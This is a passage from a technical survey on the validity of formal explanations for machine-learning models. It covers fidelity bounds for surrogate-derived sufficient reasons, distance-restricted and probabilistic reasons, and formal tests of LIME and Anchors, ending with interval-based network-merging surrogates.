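A reason deduced from the surrogate g is certain only for g, but the user wants a reason for the prediction of the black box f. Marques-Silva treats the step from g to f as a conjecture, which he attributes to the ASTERYX paper. The conjecture is that if g and f agree with high probability on inputs close to the instance, then a rigorous explanation of g's prediction, whether a sufficient reason or a counterfactual, is also a sufficiently accurate explanation of f's.

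Boumazouza and colleagues present the step with more confidence. They call a forest locally faithful if it is highly accurate near the instance, and they list local faithfulness among the advantages of their approach. Marques-Silva objected that nobody had shown in practice that explanations computed for the surrogate are accurate enough for the complex model. No direct test of the conjecture appears to have been published since. State and colleagues came closest when they checked rules from surrogate trees against XGBoost, but those were path rules, not sufficient reasons.

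The conjecture also leaves open how accurate is "sufficiently accurate". Simple arithmetic answers part of that question.

### How fidelity limits the error

Let e be the share of the neighbourhood on which the surrogate g and the model f disagree, so output fidelity is 1 − e. Let R be the set of inputs that satisfy a reason deduced from g, and let q be the reason's coverage, the share of the neighbourhood that lies in R. Both g and f predict class c for the instance.

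1. The solver has proved that g predicts c everywhere in R.
2. Wherever f departs from c inside R, it therefore also disagrees with g.
3. The inputs on which g and f disagree make up a share e of the neighbourhood, so f departs from c inside R on at most that share.
4. Dividing by q turns this into a share of R:

Pr[f(z) ≠ c | z in R] ≤ e / q

The table gives the largest possible share of covered inputs on which f departs from the predicted class.

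| Coverage of the reason (q) | Fidelity 95% (e = 5%) | Fidelity 99% (e = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% |
| 5% | 100% | 20% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% |

Anchors requires a rule to hold for f in at least 95% of the cases it covers. A reason with 20% coverage is guaranteed to meet this threshold only if the surrogate's fidelity is at least 99%. If the fidelity is 95%, the guarantee holds only for a reason that covers the whole neighbourhood, which explains nothing because every case there satisfies it.

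In the digit experiments, a neighbourhood contained about 200 images on average. If a forest misjudges ten of them and a reason covers eleven, the forest could be right about the image being explained and wrong about the other ten that the reason covers.

*Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023) similarly objects that a surrogate with 99% fidelity may still mislead on one prediction in every hundred. A reason deduced from the surrogate can fail more often than that, because the surrogate's errors may all lie in the small region the reason covers. At 99% fidelity, a reason that covers 2% of the neighbourhood could fail on half of that region.

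These are worst cases. If g's errors were spread evenly, then at 95% fidelity f would give a different class from the one predicted on about 5% of the covered inputs, however many inputs the reason covers. But a surrogate's errors often cluster, because it is too simple to express some detail of f and the inputs affected by that detail tend to lie close together.

An explainer can do better than the bound by measuring the error inside the region. In REASONX, the confidence of a leaf in a surrogate tree is the estimated probability that f gives the same output there. The average error over all leaves, weighted by coverage, is exactly e, so a tree with 95% fidelity can have many perfect leaves and a few very bad ones. A sufficient reason usually drops some of a path's conditions and covers parts of several leaves, so its error needs to be measured separately.

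Only one kind of error matters for any given reason. If g predicts refusal throughout R, the inputs that g wrongly approves lie outside R, so they don't affect whether the reason holds for f. The explainer can therefore replace e with the share of the neighbourhood that g refuses and f approves, which may be much smaller.

### A missed counterfactual

Some surrogates reach the bound exactly. Suppose f approves applicants who have a steady job and also have savings or own a home. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", f = x₁ and (x₂ or x₃). The surrogate looks only at the job, so g = x₁. The applicant has all three, (1,1,1), and the neighbourhood consists of all eight possible applicants, each equally likely. Both models refuse the four applicants without a steady job. These are the other four:

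| Job (x₁) | Savings (x₂) | Home (x₃) | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse | approve |

The surrogate and the model f disagree on one of the eight applicants in the neighbourhood, so the fidelity is 87.5%. The solver deduces the reason "steady job", which covers half of the applicants. The reason can fail for at most 12.5% / 50%, or 25%, of the applicants it covers, and f does refuse one of those four.

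The surrogate g also misses a counterfactual. Either of two minimal changes would make the model f refuse this applicant, losing the job or losing both the savings and the home, but only losing the job changes g's prediction.

The false reason and the missing counterfactual are the same mistake. By the duality between reasons and counterfactuals, a sufficient reason for f must contain at least one feature from each of f's counterfactuals. "Steady job" contains neither savings nor home, the features in the second counterfactual, so changing both can still change f's prediction. The correct reasons for f are "steady job and savings" and "steady job and home". In general, a set of facts fails to guarantee f's prediction exactly when f has a counterfactual that leaves all those facts unchanged.

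One query to f is enough to test a counterfactual, as with the digit images. If f rejects the applicant when the steady job is removed, the counterfactual holds for f, even if the surrogate is poor elsewhere. *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* describes methods that skip the surrogate and search on f directly, so their counterfactuals have full fidelity by construction. A surrogate can still be useful for finding candidates quickly.

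One query does not show that every part of the change is necessary. In the refused-loan example, raising the income and clearing the debts secured the loan, but the higher income alone was enough. For a change to k yes-or-no features, checking all the smaller changes takes up to 2ᵏ − 2 further queries. Testing the counterfactuals deduced from the surrogate also cannot reveal any others, such as the loss of savings and home.

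A claim that a counterfactual is the *nearest* one is harder to test. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) points out that the claim implies f gives every closer input the same answer as it gives the instance. The paper suggests estimating from samples how often this is true, as one would for a rule.

Sampling can disprove a sufficient reason but cannot prove it. According to Cooper and Amgoud, being certain of a reason for a black box requires searching the whole input space. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) notes that most model-agnostic methods offer no guarantee, although one line of work obtains a probabilistic guarantee from queries alone.

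### Near the instance or everywhere

In the example above, the neighbourhood included every possible applicant. Suppose the explainer instead samples only those who differ from the instance in at most one fact. There are four, counting the instance itself, and g matches f on all of them, so the fidelity is 100%. The solver still returns "steady job".

This reason covers everyone with a steady job, so the applicant with a steady job but neither savings nor a home is a counterexample. That applicant differs from the instance in two facts and so never appeared in the sample. The bound applies only to inputs in the neighbourhood, so it does not rule out this counterexample.

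ASTERYX has this mismatch because Boumazouza and colleagues fit each forest within a chosen radius of the instance but define sufficient reasons over all inputs. The mismatch can also make reasons too long. The solver may have to keep a feature only because the forest changes its answer on some input outside that radius, where it was not fitted to f.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, give a definition that removes the mismatch. A set S is a distance-restricted sufficient reason if it is a minimal set such that:

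for every input z: if zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, and ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε, then g(z) = g(x)

Here ‖z − x‖ is the distance between z and the instance x. It can be the number of changed features, the total size of the changes or another standard measure. A distance-restricted counterfactual must likewise change the prediction while staying within ε of the instance. The duality between reasons and counterfactuals still holds. "Steady job" is a correct reason for both f and g when at most one fact may change.

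Their example has three numeric features. The classifier predicts 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and the instance is (1,1,1). Without a limit on distance, the reason must include all three features, since a large enough change to any one of them alters the prediction. If the changes can add up to at most 1, x₁ alone is a sufficient reason, because when x₁ stays at 1, 4x₁ is 4 and x₂ + x₃ can reach only 3.

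The reason depends on ε. In the same example, no change of total size 0.5 or less alters the prediction, so the reason is empty. For ε between 0.5 and 2, the reason is x₁. For ε above 2, x₂ + x₃ can exceed 4, so the reason must include all three features. Each reason is correct for its distance, so an explanation that omits the distance is incomplete.

ASTERYX could adopt this definition fairly easily. For yes-or-no features, "at most r features change" is a counting condition, like the forest's majority vote, so ASTERYX could add it to the hard clauses. In the voting example, every counterfactual flips exactly two votes, so the three reasons would stay the same if r were two or more, and the reason would be empty if r were one.

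Limiting the distance would not be enough for the digit images, though. More than 10²⁰⁰ black-and-white images lie within the radius of 250 pixels around any given one. The forest learned from about 200 of them, all pictures of handwriting. Most of the others look like noise, and the forest's fidelity on handwriting is not evidence that it agrees with the model on them.

The restricted definition has had more effect on methods that work directly on f. Huang and Marques-Silva compute reasons with tools that search for adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that get a different prediction. Their simplest algorithm drops features one at a time, as in the loan example, but checks each one with a single search within distance ε.

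Earlier exact methods could explain neural networks with a few tens of units. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) reports that distance-restricted explanations, which give up global validity, have made it feasible to explain much more complex networks. *FAME* (2026) uses them as its standard notion of a formal explanation. Computing these explanations relies on a tool that proves the absence of adversarial examples. Such a tool has to analyse the network itself, so someone who can only query f cannot use this method.

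### Reasons that hold with a stated probability

Even near the instance, a strict sufficient reason must hold for every input. A probabilistic one may have exceptions:

Pr[g(z) = g(x) | zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S] ≥ δ

Marques-Silva gives the example of a decision tree with five yes-or-no features, where a strict reason includes two of them. If only one of the two stays fixed, sixteen inputs are possible, and the tree makes the same prediction for fourteen of them, or 87.5%. With a threshold δ of 0.85, that one feature is enough. An anchor must meet the same kind of condition, but for f.

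A probabilistic reason for g can also transfer to f. Among the covered inputs, g departs from the predicted class on at most 1 − δ, and f disagrees with g on at most e/q. In the worst case these errors add up, so:

Pr[f(z) = c | z in R] ≥ δ − e/q

By this formula, a less strict reason can have a better guarantee. Suppose the fidelity is 99% and a strict reason covers 5% of the neighbourhood. The reason then holds for f on at least 80% of the inputs it covers. Dropping one fact might double the coverage to 10% while g still makes the same prediction for 95% of the covered inputs. The shorter reason then holds for f on at least 85% of the inputs it covers.

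All these probabilities depend on how likely each input is. Marques-Silva's example treats all inputs as equally likely, whereas *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) defines probabilistic reasons relative to a chosen distribution. This choice can change the result considerably. "Steady job" holds for f in 75% of cases if all applicants are equally likely, but in 99% if only one in a hundred people with a steady job has neither savings nor a home. The formula is correct only if δ, e and q all refer to the same distribution. Someone who measures fidelity on sampled neighbours therefore cannot combine that measurement with a δ that counts every possible input equally.

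Finding small probabilistic reasons is extremely hard for Boolean circuits in general. For a decision tree, the explainer can compute the probability quickly by counting the inputs that reach each leaf. This is why Marques-Silva suggests replacing the random forest with a simpler surrogate, such as a decision tree or a naive Bayes classifier. The simpler surrogate may have lower fidelity, which would raise e and offset some of the gain.

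### Reasons that contradict each other

An explainer can also look for reasons directly in f's recorded predictions, without a surrogate. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines such reasons by replacing "every input" with "every input in the sample". A set of facts about an instance is then sufficient if every recorded input that shares them got the same prediction. One pass through the records can check this, and the result is true of f on the recorded inputs. Problems arise when someone compares the reasons for different instances.

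Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, list ten properties that such a method might have. Four of them are enough to cause a conflict:

- *Feasibility*: an explanation consists of facts about the instance.
- *Success*: every instance gets at least one explanation.
- *Coherence*: no possible input satisfies the explanations of two different predictions.
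- *Irreducibility*: if any fact is dropped from an explanation, some recorded input with a different prediction satisfies the rest.

No method can have all four on every set of records. The proof needs only three records, which might look like this for a bank:

| Applicant | Guarantor | Late payment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | no | yes | refuse |
| Ben | yes | no | approve |
| Cleo | no | no | ask for documents |

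Nobody else paid late, so "late payment" is sufficient for Ana's refusal. "No guarantor" is not, because Cleo has no guarantor either. An explanation naming both facts would be reducible, so "late payment" is the only explanation. Similarly, Ben's only explanation is "guarantor". But an applicant with a late payment and a guarantor would satisfy both explanations. Since these are supposed to guarantee a refusal and an approval respectively, at least one must be false of the bank's model.

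The conflict arises because the records include no applicant with both a guarantor and a late payment. If they included one whom the bank approved, "late payment" would not be a valid reason for refusal. Sufficient reasons that hold for all inputs cannot conflict in this way.

Amgoud and colleagues would give up irreducibility. They keep success because lawmakers have given people a right to an explanation, and coherence because explanations should not be erroneous. One of their methods keeps only the explanations that cannot conflict with any other valid explanation. They tested it on data describing 101 zoo animals by 16 features each. By the shortest explanations, an antelope is a mammal because it gives milk and a crow is a bird because it has feathers, so an animal with feathers that gives milk would be both a mammal and a bird. The conflict-free explanation they found for the antelope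 lists 14 of the 16 features, including that it is not venomous and has a tail.

Their *surrogate explainer* gives much shorter answers. It fits a model g that matches f on every recorded input, then deduces reasons from g over all possible inputs. Because g makes exactly one prediction for each input, no input can satisfy reasons for two different predictions. A suitable decision tree always exists, since the learner can keep splitting until every recorded input has its own leaf. For the zoo, the tree first tests whether the animal gives milk. The reason for the antelope is "gives milk", and the reason for the crow is "gives no milk and has feathers".

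This coherence comes entirely from g. For the bank, one tree might test for late payments first and predict refusal for anyone who paid late, so Ana's reason is "late payment" and Ben's is "guarantor and no late payment". Another tree might test for a guarantor first, which gives Ana "late payment and no guarantor" and Ben "guarantor". Both trees are coherent and match all three records, but they give different predictions for the applicant with a guarantor and a late payment. If the bank would ask that applicant for documents, both trees are wrong about them.

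Amgoud and colleagues themselves warn that the choice of surrogate is essentially arbitrary and that its reasons do not necessarily correspond to the reasons of f over all inputs. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) also requires a surrogate to match every observation, which is stricter than usual, but likewise gives no guarantee about unobserved behaviour.

Two of Amgoud and colleagues' other results strengthen the warning. Any explanation that the records do not refute belongs to some coherent set of explanations that covers every recorded instance. For any such set, some surrogate matches all the records and makes every explanation in the set sufficient. So as long as no record contradicts an explanation, its defender can always find a perfectly matching surrogate from which to prove it, and the proof alone is no reason to prefer that explanation to its rivals.

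Two surrogates that match all the records but give different reasons must disagree on some input. If the explainer can still query f, that input is a good one to query next. For the bank, a single query about an applicant with a guarantor and a late payment would rule out at least one of the two trees.

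## How often surrogate and rule explanations are correct when tested

Someone who can only query a model can refute a reason with one counterexample, but can rarely prove that there are none. With access to the model's internals, a solver can settle the question. The tester translates f itself into a formula, adds the conditions A named in the explanation, and asks for an exception:

find an input z such that z satisfies A and f(z) ≠ f(x)

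If the solver proves that no such input exists, the conditions guarantee the prediction. Otherwise it returns a counterexample. For example, given the bank's points and the reason "late payment and high debts", it would return the home owner with an adequate income, whom the bank approves. The test works for any explanation that names conditions, whether it came from LIME, Anchors or a logic surrogate.

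### Searching for a counterexample

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva ran this test on LIME and Anchors in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019). Their models were boosted trees, in which each tree adds a score to one class and the model predicts the class with the highest total. Their solver handles both true-or-false variables and arithmetic, so they could write each path through a tree as a statement such as "if the animal is venomous, this tree's score is 0.0290".

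That statement comes from their small example, which classifies animals with seven trees that each test one feature. Anchors explained the prediction for a pit viper with the rule that an animal with no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins is a reptile. The example lists the viper as toothless. A toad meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The viper scores 0.0290 for "reptile" because it is venomous, and −0.0547 for "amphibian" because it has a tail. The toad has neither venom nor a tail, so it scores −0.0445 for "reptile" and 0.0079 for "amphibian". The model does not use hair or teeth, so two of the anchor's four conditions could not have affected the prediction.

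The solver can also repair an explanation. It drops facts about the viper one at a time, as in the loan example, but leaves the anchor's conditions until last so that more of them are likely to remain. The repaired explanation is that an animal with no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail is a reptile. It omits venom because "reptile" gets the highest score for any animal with those six features, venomous or not.

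For the main experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues trained models with 50 trees per class on five data sets. They obtained an explanation from each tool for every distinct record and sorted the explanations into three groups:

- *Optimistic*: the solver finds a counterexample, so the conditions do not guarantee the prediction.
- *Pessimistic*: the conditions guarantee the prediction, but at least one of them is unnecessary.
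- *Realistic*: the conditions guarantee the prediction and all of them are necessary, which makes the explanation a sufficient reason.

| Data set | Records | LIME: optimistic | LIME: pessimistic | LIME: realistic | Anchors: optimistic | Anchors: pessimistic | Anchors: realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 5,579 | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| Lending Club | 4,414 | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
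| Recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| COMPAS | 778 | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

On every data set except Lending Club, most explanations from both tools had a counterexample. The anchors usually had too few conditions. On the German credit data they averaged 2.2, and the repaired versions averaged 9.0. On Lending Club the averages were 1.3 and 1.4, so one or two conditions were usually enough to determine that model's prediction.

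LIME had fewer optimistic explanations than Anchors on the other four data sets, but this was partly because of how it was set up. The user must choose how many features LIME names, and Ignatiev and colleagues used the size of an explanation they already knew to be valid and minimal, which an ordinary user would not know. LIME could therefore name many more features than Anchors did on the German data.

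Checking an explanation took less than 0.2 seconds on average on four of the data sets and 1.3 seconds on the German data. Repairs on the German data took about 8 seconds, and finding the shortest valid explanation took about 63 seconds.

### Counting the exceptions

An explanation counts as optimistic whether it has one counterexample or millions. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, measured how common the exceptions to anchors are. They used a program that estimates how many inputs satisfy a formula, and calculated

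precision = (inputs that satisfy A and get the predicted class) / (inputs that satisfy A)

Narodytska and colleagues computed anchors for 300 inputs from each of three data sets, with the usual precision threshold of 0.95. The black boxes were small binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1. The formula for the census network had about 50,000 variables and 202,000 clauses. Anchors estimated the precision of its rules at over 0.99 on average. The table shows how far the counted precision fell below that estimate. An input is "near the instance" if it differs from the instance in at most half of the features that the anchor leaves open.

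| Data set | Average gap, all inputs | Average gap, near the instance |
|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Census income | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The average census anchor held for about 65% of the possible inputs it covered, and for about 79% of those near the instance. Even the Lending Club anchors averaged below 0.95, although 97% of the Lending Club anchors for the boosted trees were flawless. An anchor's reliability therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

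### Judging anchors by their own standard

Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, repeats the 2019 boosted-tree results for Anchors, now labelling 80.5% of the census anchors "incorrect", 1.6% "redundant" and 17.9% "correct". All the percentages are unchanged, so this table is not a second experiment. He concludes that nobody should use model-agnostic explanations where trust matters.

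A defender of Anchors could reply that this standard is too strict. Ribeiro and colleagues require an anchor to hold with a probability of at least 0.95 under a sampling distribution, not for every possible input. An anchor that leaves 20 yes-or-no features open covers about a million inputs. If it fails on one of them, it counts as incorrect even though it holds for 99.9999% of them. The test is even harsher on LIME, whose weights were never meant to guarantee a prediction. However, Marques-Silva quotes the Anchors paper's statement that changes to the remaining features "do not matter", which a user could easily take literally.

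The counting study allows exceptions, but it gives every combination of features equal weight. The census features include sex, marital status and family role, so a never-married female "husband" counts as much as a typical husband. According to Marques-Silva, model-agnostic methods sample from a distribution inferred from the training data, where such combinations should be rare. Considering only inputs near the instance does not exclude them. Marques-Silva acknowledges that some inputs may be impossible, and reports that later work that took background knowledge into account found less negative results on average.

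Anchors does much better on realistic inputs. In the comparisons described earlier, State and colleagues measured an average precision of 0.930 for its rules, and Takemura and Inoue measured 0.99 for a random forest on census data. The first figure is slightly below the 0.95 threshold but much higher than the counts suggest.

The 2019 figures still show that most anchors are not sufficient reasons, since at least 80% of them had a counterexample on four of the five data sets. The figures do not show that anchors miss their 95% target. The gaps found by counting are a reason not to rely on an anchor for unusual inputs, but they are little evidence about typical ones.

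The favourable results are more reliable. The 97.0% of Lending Club anchors that passed have no exceptions among all possible inputs, so they are valid under any distribution. The toad also remains a fair counterexample because it is in the data set.

The right standard for judging reasons deduced from a logic surrogate depends on what the user is told. A statement that two facts guarantee the bank's refusal is false if there is a single exception, but if the statement is only that they usually lead to a refusal, it needs a probability and the distribution of cases over which that probability is calculated.

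### Consistency and sufficiency

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* defines two measures that take the distribution into account. Let e(x) be the explanation that a method gives for x, and draw z from the inputs that the model meets in practice:

consistency at x = Pr[f(z) = f(x) | e(z) = e(x)]

sufficiency at x = Pr[f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies e(x)]

Consistency compares inputs that receive the same explanation, while sufficiency covers every input for which the explanation is true, including inputs that receive a different explanation. For an anchor, sufficiency is the same as precision. For a reason deduced from a surrogate, it is reason validity expressed as a probability. Averaging either measure over all inputs gives a score for the whole method.

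The loan example shows how consistency and sufficiency can differ. Suppose the explainer gives the reason "late payment and low income" to everyone it fits, and "late payment and high debts" to the other applicants whom the surrogate refuses. Only two of the sixteen applicants receive the second reason. Both have adequate incomes, but the bank refuses the one who rents and approves the one who owns a home, so the consistency at the renter is 1/2. The second reason is true of four applicants in all, and the bank refuses three of them, so its sufficiency is 3/4.

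With real data, the calculation is equally simple. The paper gives the example of a married 38-year-old farm worker whom a boosted-tree model predicted to earn at most $50,000. Anchors produced one rule for this person with the threshold set to 0.5 and a longer one with the threshold set to 0.95. These are the results on the test records:

| Threshold | Records that satisfy the rule | Same prediction | Sufficiency | Records given this rule | Consistency |
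|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,438 | 7,049 | 0.95 | 2,364 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 1,690 | 1,655 | 0.98 | 53 | 1.0 |

The stricter threshold raised sufficiency by only three percentage points and cut the rule's coverage by more than three quarters. Both rules look less impressive given that about three quarters of the people in this data set earn at most $50,000.

If the surrogate is a decision tree and the explanation is the path an input follows, consistency and sufficiency are always equal, because every input that satisfies a path's conditions also follows that path. The two measures can differ for deduced reasons, because these can overlap, as the two loan reasons do.

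Consistency and sufficiency are hard to estimate when explanations rarely repeat. The paper's estimator compares records that share an explanation or satisfy the same one, and it scores any explanation that fits only one record as zero. A method that highlighted every word therefore scored 0.0 on both measures in a test on film reviews, although its true scores were 1.0. In the same test, Anchors scored 0.54 for consistency and 0.61 for sufficiency, but these figures are also too low by an unknown amount. The estimate took 4,300 records to reach 0.9 for a decision tree with 2,048 leaves, even though the tree's explanations of its own predictions were perfect.

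The paper also proves that if every explanation is different, no finite sample can distinguish a perfect method from one whose true scores are 0.5. This is a problem for the digit explanations from ASTERYX, because a reason that fixes many individual pixels may fit only one image in the data set. Testing it would require generating new images that share those pixels, and the result would depend on how they were generated.

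Scores can also change with the population. In another of the paper's experiments, the census records were split into two groups, one with most of the low earners and the other with most of the high earners. Anchors had the highest consistency of four methods in the first group (0.934), while SHAP had the highest in the second (0.885). A bank that starts lending to a different kind of customer would need to test its explanations again.

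### Recent comparisons of explanation methods

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications and sorted their metrics for scoring explanations into 41 groups, but found no standard way to evaluate an explanation. Many studies still rely on a few examples that look convincing. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that when an explanation looks strange, a person cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is wrong.

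In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested whether they could rebuild a model's outputs from its explanations. For LIME and SHAP, they averaged the contributions that each method assigned to a feature into a curve showing how the output changes with that feature. They then predicted the model's output for a new input by reading one value off each curve and adding the values up. They fitted only the overall level.

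Selbæk and Hammer did this for four kinds of model on 13 real data sets. SHAP reproduced the models best, with an average R² of 0.798, and LIME did worst, with 0.540. Two methods that plot the average effect of each feature scored 0.702 and 0.713. When they rescaled each curve to fit the model, LIME's average rose to 0.762 and SHAP's only to 0.823. LIME's curves thus had roughly the right shape but the wrong scale. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to how LIME fits its local models, which shrinks the weights towards zero.

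They also checked whether their score and several established ones could detect deliberate damage to an explanation. Shuffling the values along each curve reduced LIME's R² from 0.540 to −0.218, which is worse than always predicting the average. Infidelity, an established metric, failed to detect the shuffling, and two others, complexity and sparseness, gave damaged explanations better scores than intact ones. A good score on one of these metrics is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

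The rebuilding test adds up the separate effects of facts, so it cannot represent two facts that matter only in combination. Sufficient reasons often involve such combinations, like "late payment and low income" at the bank.

Surrogates and extracted rules can represent combinations. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways to replace a random forest with a readable model, using 11 simulated problems and 67 real data sets. Some methods fit a new model to the forest's predictions. Others select or build a single tree to represent the forest, or extract rules from the forest's paths. To keep the results readable, most tree methods had to put at least a tenth of the training data in each leaf, which limits each tree to ten leaves.

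No method was best at everything. On the 39 classification data sets, inTrees had the best average rank for matching the forest's outputs. inTrees takes rules from the forest's trees, shortens them and puts them in order. The first rule that fits an input decides the prediction. Two kinds of ordinary decision tree, fitted to the forest's predictions, ranked next. All three methods translate easily into logic. On the 28 regression data sets, SLIM matched the forest's outputs most closely on 23. SLIM puts a small additive model in each leaf, so reasoning about it with a solver would require arithmetic.

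These are rankings, so they show which method came closest to the forest but not how close it came. They also cover different sets of problems because some methods crashed or ran out of time. Node Harvest, for example, produced results for only 13 of the 28 regression data sets.

A method can also match a forest without learning from it. inTrees chooses its rules by their errors on the true labels, not on the forest's predictions. In the classification simulations, a decision tree trained only on the true labels had one of the two best average ranks for agreement with the forest. Two models that learn the same pattern from the same data will often agree, so a surrogate's output fidelity is more informative when reported alongside the fidelity of such a tree.

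Mairhöfer and colleagues also compared the variables each method used with those the forest used. In one simulation, where the class depended on whether exactly one of two variables was present, RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best, but its use of variables was not very similar to the forest's. They conclude that agreement on predictions is not enough to explain a forest. They did not test whether the conditions in any individual rule guaranteed the forest's prediction.

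### Testing deduced reasons directly

Most published tests concern LIME, Anchors or output fidelity. Few directly test reasons deduced from logic surrogates, although users of these methods need such tests most. ASTERYX's forests match the black box around 95% of the time, but a forest's errors may be concentrated in the small region that a reason covers. The closest test so far, by State and colleagues, did not include sufficient reasons.

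Narodytska and colleagues have already turned networks like those in the digit experiments into formulas, so the necessary tools exist. For each reason deduced from the forest, a solver could search for an image that has the same values for the named pixels but that the network classifies differently. A counting program could then estimate how common such images are. The digit networks have 784 inputs, so their formulas may be much harder to solve than those for the census data.

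If they are too hard, the tester could sample images instead. Narodytska and colleagues note that sampling can estimate an anchor's precision very efficiently when the inputs are unrestricted, although a test on digits would also need realistic images.

Such an experiment could also test the conjecture that a reason deduced from a sufficiently faithful surrogate is accurate for the model. The tester would fit several surrogates to the same network, each with a different output fidelity, deduce reasons from each one, and record each reason's coverage and the share of realistic images on which it fails. If failures became rare as fidelity rose, even for reasons with low coverage, users could trust a surrogate's fidelity score more. Otherwise, the explainer would have to test each reason on the network before giving it to anyone.

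## Surrogates whose conclusions are guaranteed to carry over

One can avoid testing every reason on the model by building a surrogate whose reasons are guaranteed to hold for the model. Someone who has a neural network's weights can build one by shrinking the network and tracking all the error this introduces.

### A smaller network with error bounds

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) shrink a network by merging neurons that have similar outputs. For example, many neurons in a layer may have outputs close to 1 for all the inputs being considered. The method removes these neurons, computes the range their outputs must lie in, and adds the effect of that range to the next layer. The smaller network then outputs an interval for each class instead of a single score. A set S of feature values is sufficient for this network if, whatever values the other features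 take, the lowest possible score for the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score for any other class.

Any set that is sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original network f:

1. Take any input z that has the feature values in S. For this input, the true outputs of the removed neurons lie inside the ranges that replaced them.
2. The next layer adds up these outputs, so its true values lie inside the intervals that the small network computes. The same holds for each later layer, so f's final scores for z lie inside the small network's output intervals.
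3. Since S is sufficient for the small network, the bottom of the predicted class's interval is at least as high as the top of every other interval.
4. So f's score for the predicted class is at least as high as its score for any other class. Ties aside, f makes the same prediction for z.

This argument does not depend on output fidelity. The surrogate is never wrong on any input, so errors cannot concentrate in the region that a reason covers.

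An explanation that is minimal for the small network is not necessarily minimal for f. The intervals can be wider than the range of scores f produces, so they may overlap even when f's prediction never changes. The explanation may then include a feature that isn't needed to guarantee f's prediction.

The paper's toy network shows both effects. It has three inputs between 0 and 1, three hidden neurons, two outputs and only positive weights. For the input (0, 1, 1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46, so the network predicts class 2. If the second and third features stay at 1 while the first varies, the first hidden neuron, with weights 2, 2 and 1, has an output between 3 and 5. The second neuron has the same range, and the third ranges from 6 to 7. Merging all three gives one neuron with the range 3 to 7. Class 1 has a total weight of 4 on these neurons, so its score lies between 12 and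 28. Class 2 has a total weight of 7 and a constant of 10, so its score lies between 31 and 59. These intervals do not overlap, so the second and third features are sufficient for the prediction in both the merged and original networks.

| Network | Fixed features | Class 1 | Class 2 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three neurons merged | second and third | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | no |
| Original | second and third | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | no |
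| All three neurons merged | third | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | yes |
| First two neurons merged | third | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | no |

A slightly larger network can show that the third feature is enough by itself, so the pair of features was a minimal reason only for the smallest network.

This simple way of merging works because all the weights are positive. If two neurons had weights of 1 and −1, their weights would sum to 0 and the merged neuron would have no effect, even if the two differed greatly. The real method avoids this problem by multiplying each removed neuron's range by that neuron's own weight.

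To get a minimal reason for f, Bassan and colleagues start with 10% of the neurons and try to drop one feature at a time. If the intervals stay apart without a feature, they drop it. If not, they take a counterexample from the small network and run it through f. If f's prediction changes, they keep the feature. Otherwise the counterexample is an artifact of the merging, so they restore another 10% of the neurons and check again, up to the full network if necessary. This finds the same minimal reason as a search on the full network.

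The tests used handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). "Pixels left" is the average size of the reason when the search reached its time limit of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 seconds respectively. Digit images have 784 pixels and the others have 1,024.

| Images | Seconds, full network | Seconds, with merging | Pixels left, full network | Pixels left, with merging |
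|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 208 | 122 | 409 | 204 |
| Objects | 1,838 | 1,181 | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 | 10,235 | 502 | 231 |

Changing the network's size during the search was important. For digits, always using 10% of the neurons left 507 pixels at the time limit, because the intervals were too wide. Always using 90% left 373, because each check was slow.

The reasons are distance-restricted, so the guarantee holds only if each pixel outside a reason changes by at most 0.01 for digits and traffic signs, or 0.001 for photographs. A reason with 204 pixels therefore doesn't guarantee the prediction if someone paints over the rest of the image. The size of a reason also depends heavily on the permitted change. In a separate test on digits, the average reason grew from 59 pixels to 219 when the permitted change rose from 0.007 to 0.012.

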